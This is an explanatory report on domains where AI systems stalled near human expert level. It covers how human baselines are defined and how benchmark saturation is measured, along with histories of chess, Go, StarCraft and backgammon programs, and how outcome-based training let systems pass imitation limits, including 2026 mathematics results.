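# Domains where AI stalled near human expert level, and why

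## What counts as a stall near human expert level?

A *stall* is a period in which the best artificial intelligence (AI) systems remain at or just below the level of top human experts. In translation and the reading of mammograms (breast X-rays), for example, systems reached the level of good professionals and then seemed to stay near it for years. Chess programs, by contrast, caught up with the world champion in the 1990s and kept improving.

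To predict when AI will exceed people at a skill, forecasters need to know how common stalls are and what causes them. Stalls are harder to identify than they seem, because "human level" can mean several very different levels, and because a test score can stop rising while the ability it is meant to measure keeps improving.

### The human range and four bars inside it

The *human range* on a task runs from a beginner's performance to that of the best living person. The range is unusually clear in chess because players have Elo ratings, which depend on their wins and losses against each other. A beginner is rated about 800 and a world champion about 2800, according to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*. Few tasks have such a scale, and testers often compare AI with only part of the human range. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that poker programs played almost exclusively against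 professionals, which makes it hard to say when they passed an average player.

People who write "human level" may have any of four bars in mind. The lowest is usually the crowd worker, whom researchers hire online, by the task, and who often has no background in the subject. Above that comes the typical professional, who does the task for a living, and then the top expert, one of the best people in the field. The fourth bar is a panel of experts who pool their answers by vote, average or discussion. Suppose a system scores 88 on a test of 100 questions, and four groups of people get these invented scores:

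| Bar | Human score | Verdict on a system that scores 88 |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker | 70 | far above human level |
| Typical professional | 82 | above human level |
| Top expert | 93 | below human level |
| Panel of experts | 96 | below human level |

A company that calls its system "superhuman" and a critic who says it has not reached human level can both be right if they mean different levels of human performance. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of a yearly survey of AI, plots a range of benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) against a single line at 100% for human performance. Readers cannot tell from that line which level each benchmark used.

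Panels tend to score highest because individual mistakes cancel. If three experts each get 80% of questions right and err independently, their majority vote is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. Averaging does not remove a *shared error*, which is a mistake that most experts make in the same way, and the gain vanishes when all their mistakes are shared. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports a test in which fifteen experts looked at screenshots of competing versions of a web page and predicted which version had won a live trial on real visitors (an A/B test). They were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote got 24 of 50 trials right. The correlation between their answers was 0.54, so the fifteen experts carried about as much independent information as 15 / (1 + 14 × 0.54), or roughly 1.8, people.

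A human panel doesn't always score highest, either. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026), 73 students and crowd workers judged whether "they" in Reddit comments meant a group, nobody in particular or one specific person. Their majority vote was right 86.2% of the time, while the best model reached 94.5% and the best single person 95.7%. The 1.2-point gap between the model and that person is less than one answer, since each person judged only 48 comments, and whoever comes first among 73 people on a short test has probably had some luck.

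The bars for human level differ most on ARC, a family of puzzles in which the solver works out a hidden rule from a few coloured grids. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) gave 400 of the harder puzzles to crowd workers, about ten to a puzzle. The average success rate was 64.2%, but at least one person solved 98.8% of the puzzles. For the successor test, *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved. The public leaderboard listed a human panel at 100%, although testers had solved 66% of the items they attempted. An online post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, estimated that the average person scored 53% at most on the portion used to rank AI systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had by then reached that level, but it was barely halfway to the leaderboard's human score. The 100% is also an odd panel score because it credits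 the group with every puzzle that any two members solved, whereas a real panel would have to decide whose answers to accept.

Newer benchmarks still use different human baselines. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) uses a performer slightly above the median of ten members of the public. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in designing experiments, uses the best attempt at each task by any of the experienced researchers who tried it. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that "superforecaster level" can mean either the best individuals or the pooled prediction of a group of experts.

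### How good are the human scores?

A benchmark's *human baseline* is the human score it reports. Many benchmarks have none. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) found that 146 of the papers it coded gave a human baseline and 305 did not. When there is a baseline, it is often the least reliable number in the comparison.

Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, made this case against claims that models had surpassed people at understanding language. The specialised models they examined are now obsolete, but most of their criticisms concern the human baselines. Models beat the human baseline on six of the ten language tasks in SuperGLUE, but they usually answered the whole test, while people answered a sample as small as 3% of the questions. The human score was a majority vote of several people on some tasks and an average of individual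 scores on another. Workers on one task were paid $3.60 an hour. The answer keys also had errors. For a question about what changes an object's motion, the key marked "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false.

Some of the claims fail simply because the samples are too small. On BoolQ, a SuperGLUE task with yes-or-no questions about short passages, people scored 89.0% and the best of the five leading models scored 92.4%. The human figure came from 100 questions, so its standard error is √(0.89 × 0.11 / 100), or about 3 percentage points. The model's entire 3.4-point lead could therefore be due to which questions people happened to get. Declerck and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not establish superhuman ability or show that people were ahead.

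In a 2025 position paper on the rigour of human baselines, Wei and colleagues extended this complaint to AI evaluation in general. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, list the faults the paper documented: small or easily recruited samples, different questions for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty. Under the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), developers should state how many people took part, how they were recruited, what qualifications they had and what resources they could use. Practice remains uneven. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build working software agents, had two people attempt each task and let them use an AI coding assistant, so its baseline measures the performance of people working with AI.

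*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) proposes replacing a single human-level threshold with the share of people a system outperforms. Researchers would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to the system and to a large representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. This works well in the middle of the human range, but the sample would include too few people near the top, where stalls occur. The paper partly concedes this, saying that no practical sample is likely to capture the full scope of human ability. A thousand randomly chosen adults will seldom include a leading radiologist, so a system that beats 99% of them at reading scans could still be far worse than one.

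### Real stalls and measured stalls

In a *real stall*, ability stops improving. A *measured stall* is a flat test score, which may or may not reflect a real stall. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction. It calls a benchmark stagnated when the scores of its top models are too close to tell apart statistically, and saturated when those scores are also near the highest level the test appears to allow. Neither condition depends on the human baseline, since models can score above it while the test still separates them, or get nearly equal scores well below it.

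Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation in 60 language benchmarks. For each one, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R, then computed a saturation index, exp(−R²). An index near 1 means that the test can no longer rank the leading models. To keep huge tests from dominating, they used the square root of the number of questions as the test's size when calculating the standard error. For example, a test of 10,000 questions counts as 100. If the best model scores 90% on it and the fifth-best 88%, the standard error is 4.4 points, R is 0.45 and the index is about 0.8. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, with an index of 0.7 or more.

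That count depends heavily on the square root. Counting all 10,000 questions gives an index of practically zero for the same two-point gap. When the team tried this variant, the order of the benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% kept their grade on a five-step scale. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the claim that about half of all tests are saturated.

### Where a system gets its corrections

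Most explanations of stalls involve what a system learns from and what its examiners count as correct. A *label* is the answer paired with an example, such as the word "cat" stored with a photograph of a cat. In *imitation training*, a model learns to reproduce what people did or wrote in a given situation. A chess model trained this way learns to predict the move a human player made in a given position, and a matching prediction counts as correct even if the move was a blunder.

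In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes its own attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. For example, a chess program can play against itself and receive a reward for each win. A win is an *outcome signal*, meaning feedback from the result itself rather than from someone's opinion. Other outcome signals include a proof passing a mechanical check and the behaviour of visitors in an A/B test. Some reinforcement learning uses opinions as the reward instead, such as people's ratings of a chatbot's answers.

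A *reference standard* is whatever a test treats as the correct answer. For a mammogram, it might be the majority vote of three radiologists or the result of a biopsy. If a system flags a cancer that all three radiologists missed, it will be marked wrong when the standard is their vote but right when the standard is the biopsy.

### Five explanations and what each predicts

Five explanations for stalls recur. They overlap in places, and more than one can be true at once, but each implies a different result from changing the data, the test or the method.

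One possible explanation for a stall is the *human-data ceiling*, the idea that a model that learns from human examples cannot do better than the people who produced them. If this is right, imitation-trained systems should level off at about the standard of their sources. More examples of the same quality should barely help, but examples from better people should raise the level, and training on outcomes instead should let the system exceed it.

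*Label noise* means errors in the labels. A model may learn the errors in its training data, and errors in a test's answer key make correct answers count as wrong. If 6% of a test's labels are wrong, a perfect system scores about 94%, and one that scores 97% must be reproducing some of the errors. If label noise explains a stall, correcting the labels will change the scores without any change to the models, and specialists who re-examine the best systems' supposed mistakes will often agree with the systems.

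A test has an *evaluation ceiling* if it can't register improvement above some level. This can happen because its labels are faulty, its questions are too easy, or its reference standard is only as good as a typical professional. Scores would then stall even if the systems kept improving. Systems should bunch at the same score, and a harder test or a better reference standard should reopen a gap among them or between them and people.

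Sometimes the available information is not enough to determine the answer. If a patient's scan and history leave a 70% chance of one outcome, even the best possible predictor will be wrong three times in ten. This is called *irreducible error*. Where it sets the limit, systems of quite different design should converge on the same score, better models should not raise it, and new information should raise it for both people and machines. The web-page experts may have hit such a limit, and *The Judge Knows When It Knows* interprets the result that way because AI models did no better from the screenshots. The fact that everyone who has tried did no better than chance is weak evidence of a limit, though, because they could all be missing the same clue.

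The remaining and simplest explanation is that researchers put in too little effort or used the wrong method. If so, a stall should end when money or a new idea arrives, even if the test and the available information stay the same, while more of the old approach should achieve little. Progress on the original ARC puzzles followed this pattern, though the stall was far below expert level. The winning program of 2020 solved 20% of the hidden puzzles, and by early 2024 the best score was still about 34%, although language models had grown more than 10,000-fold over that period, according to Chollet and colleagues. Teams then began to let their systems search for solutions, or adjust themselves, while working on each puzzle. The top score in that year's competition was 55.5%, and shortly afterwards a preview of OpenAI's o3 model reached 88% on a similar hidden set, at an estimated cost of $20,000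 a puzzle.

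## How often has AI slowed down at the human level?

AI usually takes decades to progress from the level of a human beginner to that of the best people, according to the research group AI Impacts. That pace gives a baseline for judging whether stalls are unusual. The group made the fullest attempt to measure it, publishing short histories of six tasks between 2018 and 2020. For each task, its researchers looked for the year when a machine first matched a beginner and the year when one matched or passed the best people. They were interested in a view associated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that all human minds sit close together on the scale of possible minds. Some people infer from this view that an AI as good as a mediocre person will soon be as good as the best one.

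| Task | Starting point | End point | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, rating of about 800 | 2006, rating above any person's | 49 years |
| Go | before 1987, better than beginners | 2017, win over the top-ranked player | more than 30 years |
| English draughts | 1956 to 1961, at least beginner level | 1994, draws with the world champion | 33 to 38 years |
| StarCraft | 1998, beats new players | 2018, win over a strong professional | 20 years |
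| ImageNet photographs | 2012, better than untrained people | 2015, better than a practised person | 3 years |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 1996, just below specialists | 2016, level with specialists | 20 years |

AI Impacts gives about 21 years for StarCraft and about ten for diabetic retinopathy, but its dates are 20 years apart in both cases.

### Where the dates come from

Chess has the best records, though the date when programs entered the human performance range is uncertain. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), AI Impacts took the date 1957 from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec but could not find his source. It dated the end of the crossing to the year the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which rates programs by playing them against each other. The highest human rating at the time was Garry Kasparov's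 2851. If the crossing ended instead in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a six-game match, it took 40 years. AI Impacts preferred the ratings because winning one match does not make a machine the stronger player.

Early Go programs seldom entered tournaments and so had no ratings. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relied on informed guesses for the 1980s. The end date, when AI passed the best human player, can be inferred from match results. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, but they played only three games. In October DeepMind announced a version that had won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Under the Elo system's assumptions, the October version would beat Ke Jie more than half the time if the May version could beat him more than 11% of the time.

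The evidence for the draughts dates is weaker. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) relies mostly on Wikipedia and notes several discrepancies there. Its evidence for beginner-level play in 1956 includes a rise in IBM's share price after shareholders saw a program play. The program Chinook never beat the champion, Marion Tinsley, in a match. He withdrew from their 1994 match after six drawn games because he had cancer.

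*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) measures the time from the release of StarCraft, a real-time strategy game, to a win by DeepMind's AlphaStar at the game's sequel. Its table labels the end point "superhuman", but AlphaStar's opponent seems to have finished only 13th in that year's professional circuit. Many observers also complained that AlphaStar won by controlling the game faster and more accurately than any person can. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thought this complaint was mostly correct. DeepMind later limited AlphaStar's speed to that of professionals, and that version outperformed 99.8% of players, according to Gamepressure's *AI Among Top StarCraft 2 Players*. This result places it near the top of the human range but not clearly above it.

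ImageNet is a large set of photographs to be sorted into 1,000 categories, with five guesses allowed for each picture. Since nobody does this for a living, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses makeshift benchmarks for both ends of the human range. The untrained level is the median score of five people, the researchers and their friends, who got between 74% and 89% right. The trained level is the score of the better of two people who had practised on a few hundred images and learned many of the categories. That person got 5.1% of 1,500 pictures wrong, while ResNet, a single neural network from 2015, got 4.5% wrong on a different set. The standard error of the human figure is √(0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500), or about 0.6 points, which is as large as ResNet's lead.

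### Slow all the way, or stuck at the top?

Taking several decades to cross the range of human skill is not evidence of a stall. Chess programs gained about 2,100 rating points in 49 years, an average of 43 a year. A steady climb at that rate takes as long as a quick climb followed by decades stuck below the champion, so distinguishing the two requires ratings from the years in between.

Progress in Go sped up near the human level. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) recounts that programs improved gradually for decades, then went within six months from never having won a fair game against a professional to beating one of the world's best players. ImageNet systems did not stall below the level of a practised human either. For draughts, AI Impacts did not know whether progress between the two dates was gradual, and its StarCraft history has no measurements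 between beginner and professional level.

Diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina, is the only good candidate for a stall among the six. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (Johnson 2018) averages the results of 14 ophthalmologists, who caught 82% of cases and correctly cleared 95% of healthy patients. A 1996 program caught 88% and cleared 84%, so it started near the top of the human range. Published systems from 2007, 2013 and 2016 also fell short on healthy patients, clearing 77%, 59% and 72%. Google's system of late 2016 caught 97.5% and cleared 93.4%. These figures suggest a stall of twenty years, but they do not form a trend line, because the teams tested on different photographs and a program can catch more cases by raising more false alarms.

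### Did chess progress bend at the champions' level?

Chess allows a proper test, because the Swedish association published ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2023. If something about the human level slowed the programs down, their yearly rating gain should drop as they approached 2850.

| Period | Rating of the leading program | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–1995 | 1631 to 2306 | 61 |
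| 1995–2006 | 2306 to 2902 | 54 |
| 2006–2017 | 2902 to 3406 | 46 |
| 2017–2023 | 3406 to 3586 | 30 |

The gain shrinks gradually, with no sharp break at the level of human champions. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the series up to 2018 as a straight line and finds one notable departure, a jump in 2008 worth about four years of normal progress. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, reports that the Swedish rating association had moved to faster computers that year, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points. The top program's rating rose by 303 points, so better software probably accounts for much of the difference. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a 2021 blog post, dismisses the jump as a quirk of the Swedish list, but Grace found large jumps on two other lists at about the same time.

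Ratings were nearly flat for some stretches within these periods. The leading program gained only 17 points between 2003 and 2005, at about 2800. World champion Vladimir Kramnik drew with a program in 2002, and Kasparov drew with two more in 2003, six years after he had lost to Deep Blue. The ratings and draws were weak evidence that programs had stalled at the level of the best humans, although a spectator could reasonably have thought so. Deep Blue was a purpose-built machine, while its successors ran on computers that anyone could buy. The association had also used the same model of computer since 2001, so its list no longer reflected advances in hardware. Rybka then added 94 points in 2006 on that same model. The longest flat stretch came later, from 2008 to 2012, when the leader stayed near 3230 and no person was within 300 points of it.

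The blog post describes a different kind of test, which repeatedly halved the number of positions that one program, Stockfish 8, could examine per move. Starting from the weakest version, the first three doublings of computation added an average of 271 points each, the next three 105, the next three 70 and the last three 21. The best humans fall within the second group, which runs from 2716 to 3030. Individual steps are too noisy to rule out a small kink there, but returns started falling well below human level and kept falling far above it. Grace reports that in the 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson found that extra search helped his program Belle less once its rating passed 2000. Another program, Houdini 3, could use about four times as much computation as Stockfish 8 before its gains dropped below 70 points per doubling, so the design of the program affects where returns fade.

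Chess programs kept improving after they passed the human champions. By 2020 the top program was rated 3573, 671 points above Rybka's 2006 rating. In the Elo system, a player who is D points ahead should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the available points, or about 98% for a lead of 671. These later ratings need some caution because they come from programs playing one another. The association last calibrated its list against human players in 2000, and Stefan Pohl Computer Chess (2026), a site that tests chess programs, labels its ratings "Celo" on the grounds that no realistic human scale exists for such strong play. The human level has also risen, as Bilalić (2024) found in *Computers and chess masters*: top players improved markedly in the late 1990s, with personal computers and the internet, and again in the late 2010s, when neural-network programs arrived.

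### Why the human level attracts attention

Pauses can occur at any level, but people mostly notice the ones near human level. The draws of 2002 and 2003 were public events, but few people remember that chess programs stayed at a rating of 3230 for four years. Charts encourage this by marking human level, because readers tend to look for a change in the curve near the mark. Our World in Data's *Chess ability of the best computers* marks the ratings of a novice, an intermediate player, an expert and the highest-rated human ever, and the AI Index (2019) highlighted the first method to pass human performance on ImageNet.

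A test's scale can also make progress appear to slow. The best error rate in the ImageNet contest was 28.2% in 2010 and 15.3% in 2012, and ResNet reached 4.5% in 2015, though not on the contest's test pictures. The average yearly drop shrank from 6.5 percentage points to 3.6 as the systems approached the human score, but the proportion of remaining errors removed each year rose from 26% to 34%. Any score with a maximum of 100% will flatten near the top, which is also where people score on easy tasks.

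People also tend to lose interest and cut funding once a machine has won. IBM dismantled Deep Blue after the 1997 match, and the last major contest between a champion and a chess program took place in 2006. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng points out in his letter *AI Versus Human-Level Performance* that beating people is a milestone that earns a publication. A second team that beats people by a little more has a less newsworthy result. When researchers retire a benchmark soon after a system passes the human baseline, the published results end just above that baseline, and later readers may think progress stopped there. This didn't happen in chess because hobbyists kept running programs against each other for decades.

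A list of stalls compiled from memory will also make them seem more common than they are, because stalls get more press. When AI stays near expert level in a field for ten years, journalists keep writing about when machines will take over, which adds up to far more coverage than a field gets when AI passes experts without slowing down.

### When the human level is a real landmark

Ng has long taught that progress slows once a system passes people, for reasons that do not depend on selection. While a system is worse than people, its developers can pay people to label more data, ask them why the system went wrong, and use their error rate to judge how much improvement is possible. All of this gets harder when the system is better than the labellers. In *Machine Learning Yearning*, Ng gives the example of a medical system. If it has a 40% error rate, labels from a junior doctor with a 10% error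 rate are good enough. Once the system also reaches 10%, its developers need a standard closer to 2%, which a team of experienced doctors might provide. KDnuggets' *How to Improve Machine Learning Algorithms?* (2017) summarises Ng's second reason, which is that most human error in natural perception is irreducible, so there is little left to gain.

Ng's argument predicts a slowdown at the human level in tasks that depend on human labels, such as classifying photographs and retinal scans. It predicts none in games like chess and Go, because the rules determine who has won, and DeepMind trained the October 2017 version of AlphaGo entirely through self-play. ImageNet offers weak support. AI Impacts notes that progress there continued more slowly after 2015, but a score with a maximum would flatten anyway, and some of ImageNet's labels are wrong. The retinopathy systems fit the argument less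 well, because they spent twenty years at or below the specialists' level and then caught up while still learning from doctors' judgements. Ng's argument therefore explains slow progress beyond the human level better than a long delay just below it.

### What six tasks can support

One likely stall in six tasks is a poor basis for estimating a base rate. The 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 0.4% to 64% even if AI Impacts had drawn the tasks at random. Instead, it chose tasks that interested its researchers and had usable records, and four of the six are games. AI Impacts acknowledges the tilt towards board games and lists poker and arithmetic among the areas it had not investigated enough to include.

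The method also leaves out the most relevant cases, because a task gets a crossing time only after AI has passed the best experts. A field in which systems were still stuck below that level in 2020 could not appear in the table. This omission makes stalls look rarer than they are, while selective memory makes them look more common, and nobody has measured either effect.

The histories are evidence against a general rule that AI slows down on reaching the level of the best humans, since chess and Go are clear exceptions. They are much weaker evidence about skills that a system learns mainly from what people have written. All six crossings happened before large language models were in wide use, and AI Impacts warns that past crossing times are a poorer guide when progress happens in a substantially different way.

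## Do systems trained to copy people stop at people's level?

Systems trained only to copy people have mostly ended up below the best people, and in the best-documented cases they improved once developers also trained them on outcomes. This broadly fits the idea of a human-data ceiling, although the systems often end up well below the people they copy. The clearest evidence comes from backgammon, Go and StarCraft, because researchers trained both kinds of system on the same game.

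### Backgammon

Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, made the earliest of these comparisons. His backgammon program, Neurogammon, was a neural network that learned from recorded expert games. Its input was the number of checkers on each point of the board and some features Tesauro designed by hand to capture expert concepts. Neurogammon reached a strong intermediate level and won the backgammon event at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad.

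Its successor, TD-Gammon, learned by playing against itself. The network estimated how the game would end from each position, and the program chose the move with the best estimate for the side to play. After every move, training shifted the network's earlier estimates towards its latest one, and at the end of the game it shifted them towards the actual result. Over many games, information about who had won spread back from the final positions to the opening. TD-Gammon began with random weights, so its first games could last thousands of moves, compared with the usual 50 or 60 in games between people.

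*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that a self-play network without hand-made features roughly matched Neurogammon after 200,000 games. With Neurogammon's features added, it far surpassed Neurogammon. The second comparison is fairer because both programs had the same description of the board, but TD-Gammon could still play as many practice games as Tesauro chose to run, while the supply of expert games Neurogammon learned from was fixed.

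TD-Gammon came very close to the best human players. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against world-class opponents in 1991, version 2.0 lost 7 points over 38 games in 1992, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Version 2.0 had more training and also looked further ahead before moving, so some of the improvement came from search.

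TD-Gammon also revealed an error that nearly all experts shared. For about 30 years, they had played certain opening rolls by "slotting", which means leaving a checker exposed in the hope of building a strong position. TD-Gammon rated another move higher. A few top players tried it and did well in tournaments, and slotting almost disappeared. A network trained on the older expert games would have learned to slot.

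### Go

DeepMind's AlphaGo allows a cleaner comparison, because the network trained on outcomes began as an exact copy of the one trained on human moves. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a network to predict the human player's next move, using 30 million positions from the KGS online Go server. It was right 57.0% of the time on positions it had not seen. The team then had a copy of this network play against its own earlier versions. After each game, training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely.

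The copy trained on game outcomes won more than 80% of its games against the original human-trained network. An 80% score corresponds to an Elo lead of about 240 points. Neither network looked ahead in these games. In the full AlphaGo program, which searches through possible continuations, the human-trained network was better at suggesting moves to examine. Silver and colleagues suspected that people consider a wider range of promising moves, whereas outcome training concentrates on one move. The outcome-trained network still gave the program a better way to judge who was winning.

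AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught version of October 2017, started from random play and searched 1,600 simulated continuations before each move. Training then pushed the network's preferences towards the moves the search had favoured, and its forecast of the winner towards the actual winner. As a control, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained a network of the same design to predict moves in the KGS games. They tested both kinds of network on professional games:

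| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play for 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play for 40 days, larger network | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-play network beat it at Go within the first 24 hours of self-play training, when both had the same thinking time per move. The self-play network's preferred move still matched the professional's about half the time, although it had never seen a human game. Silver and colleagues also write that the human-trained network was better at predicting who won professional games, but their table of errors shows the reverse.

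The KGS games came from amateurs, so this control shows what a network can achieve by copying amateurs. A network trained only on professional games might have played better.

A program that starts by imitating people can surpass them. AlphaGo Master used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but first trained on human games, and it beat top professionals 60–0 online. DeepMind (2017) said AlphaGo Zero's method was more powerful than earlier ones because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". AlphaGo Zero later beat Master, but Master also used hand-made features, so the human games may not explain its defeat.

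### StarCraft

A system trained to copy people can also end up far below their level. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained AlphaStar to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. They then trained it further on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200. The resulting agents averaged a rating of 3,699 against human opponents online, which was better than 84% of players but about 2,500 points below the players whose wins they had copied last. Under the game's rating formula, a player with a 1,000-point lead wins about 96% of the time.

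One likely reason systems trained to copy people fall short of them is that errors accumulate. After a slightly odd move, a system faces a situation its examples do not cover, where it is more likely to make another mistake. However, one chess model trained only on human games played better than the people in its data.

After learning to imitate human players, AlphaStar agents played against one another for 44 days and received a reward for winning. The three final agents, one for each of the game's races, reached ratings of 5,835, 6,048 and 6,275. This training added more than 2,000 points to the rating from imitation alone and brought AlphaStar close to the best human players.

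Outcome training also depended heavily on the human data. In a smaller experiment, on one map and with one pairing of races, Vinyals and colleagues varied how much use they made of it:

| Training | Elo rating in the experiment |
|---|---|
| Outcomes only, no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then outcomes | 1,020 |
| As above, with a penalty for drifting from the imitation agent | 1,400 |
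| As above, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent did worse than the game's built-in "very easy" opponent, which scored 418. A player must carry out thousands of sensible actions before winning, and random play almost never finds a complete strategy. The agents learned from human games which strategies were worth exploring. In Go, by contrast, even two random players finish a game and produce a winner, so AlphaGo Zero had wins and losses to learn from at the start.

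### Robots that practise

Developers often train robots to imitate people who demonstrate a task by remote control. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence let robots trained this way practise folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and a second network used these results to predict how much longer the robot would need to finish at any given moment. If an action improved that prediction by enough, the system labelled it as good. The team then trained the robot's own network on both good and bad actions, with the label as part of its input. They later set the label to "good" so that the network would produce only good actions.

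Practice more than doubled successes per hour in making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. For T-shirts and shorts, the robots practised without any human corrections, and successful folds per hour rose by 50% over two rounds of 300 attempts each. In a stricter test, where a shirt's collar had to face up, two rounds of 600 attempts brought the success rate to 97%.

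The training method mattered as much as the practice. When Amin and colleagues used two other methods on the same data, the robots barely improved on the version trained from demonstrations. People also still judged the attempts, reset the scene, and, on some tasks, took over to correct mistakes. The study compared versions of the robot with each other, so it shows improvement over copying but not that the robots folded better or faster than a skilled person.

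### How language models get an outcome signal

Language models begin by copying people on a much larger scale. In *pretraining*, software splits a huge collection of mostly human text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, by minimising −log p, where p is that probability.

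This procedure rewards the model for matching the text, whether or not the text is true. Suppose 70% of writers complete a sentence with a popular mistake and 30% with the right answer. The model gets the best score by reproducing those proportions, even if it has enough information from elsewhere to work out which answer is right.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers adds a different kind of feedback. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe a common version, which works as follows:

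1. The model receives a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a programming task with tests, and writes several solutions.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the tests. A correct solution earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes the tokens in above-average solutions more likely and those in below-average solutions less likely, with limits on how far the model can change at once.

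If two of eight solutions are correct, for example, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution gets a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, they get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

People still influence the process because they usually supply the problems, answers and tests. But no person has to approve the reasoning, so a method that nobody has used before earns the full reward if it works. Many tasks lack answers that a program can check, which limits how widely developers can use this kind of training.

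A correct final answer can also come from faulty reasoning or a lucky guess. Proof checkers give a stricter signal. Software for the proof language Lean rejects a proof if any step doesn't follow from earlier ones by explicit rules. A valid proof passes even if no mathematician would have thought of it.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the strongest case of AI passing the best people after starting from human data. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that leading models struggled with arithmetic as recently as 2023. In July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls this the tipping point but notes that contest problems have known answers, so solving them did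 not guarantee success in research.

Open problems are a harder test because a model usually has no human solution to copy. In May 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri et al., 2026) reported that an AI system had resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. The system also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. It wrote its proofs in Lean, so software could check them without relying on a referee's opinion. That month, an internal OpenAI model also disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart.

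Larger results followed at the start of August, when OpenAI published its model's solutions to ten problems whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade. The model then put its arguments into Lean. Finding the solutions took about $2,000 of computation, according to the OpenAI statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. By early December, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. AIAIAI.FYI's news feed *Math* lists their proof as written in Lean and checked in under 48 hours.

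It is hard to tell how much faster mathematics as a whole is moving. The evaluation group METR concluded in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) that AI had probably sped it up, but that the rate of solving problems from existing lists was a crude measure. AI companies have reason to aim at famous problems, so a list of famous problems may exaggerate the speed-up elsewhere. A problem can also be relabelled as solved without a new solution. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 Erdős problems went from "open" to "solved" on one website between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier and the site had not listed those solutions.

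Lists of successes also leave out the failures. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had attempted, and Understanding AI reported that there had been unsuccessful attempts. The First Proof project avoids this by fixing the problems in advance. Johnson, in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, reports that 30 mathematicians graded AI answers to ten problems and passed seven. That total combines the results of four AI systems, so a single system may not have solved all seven.

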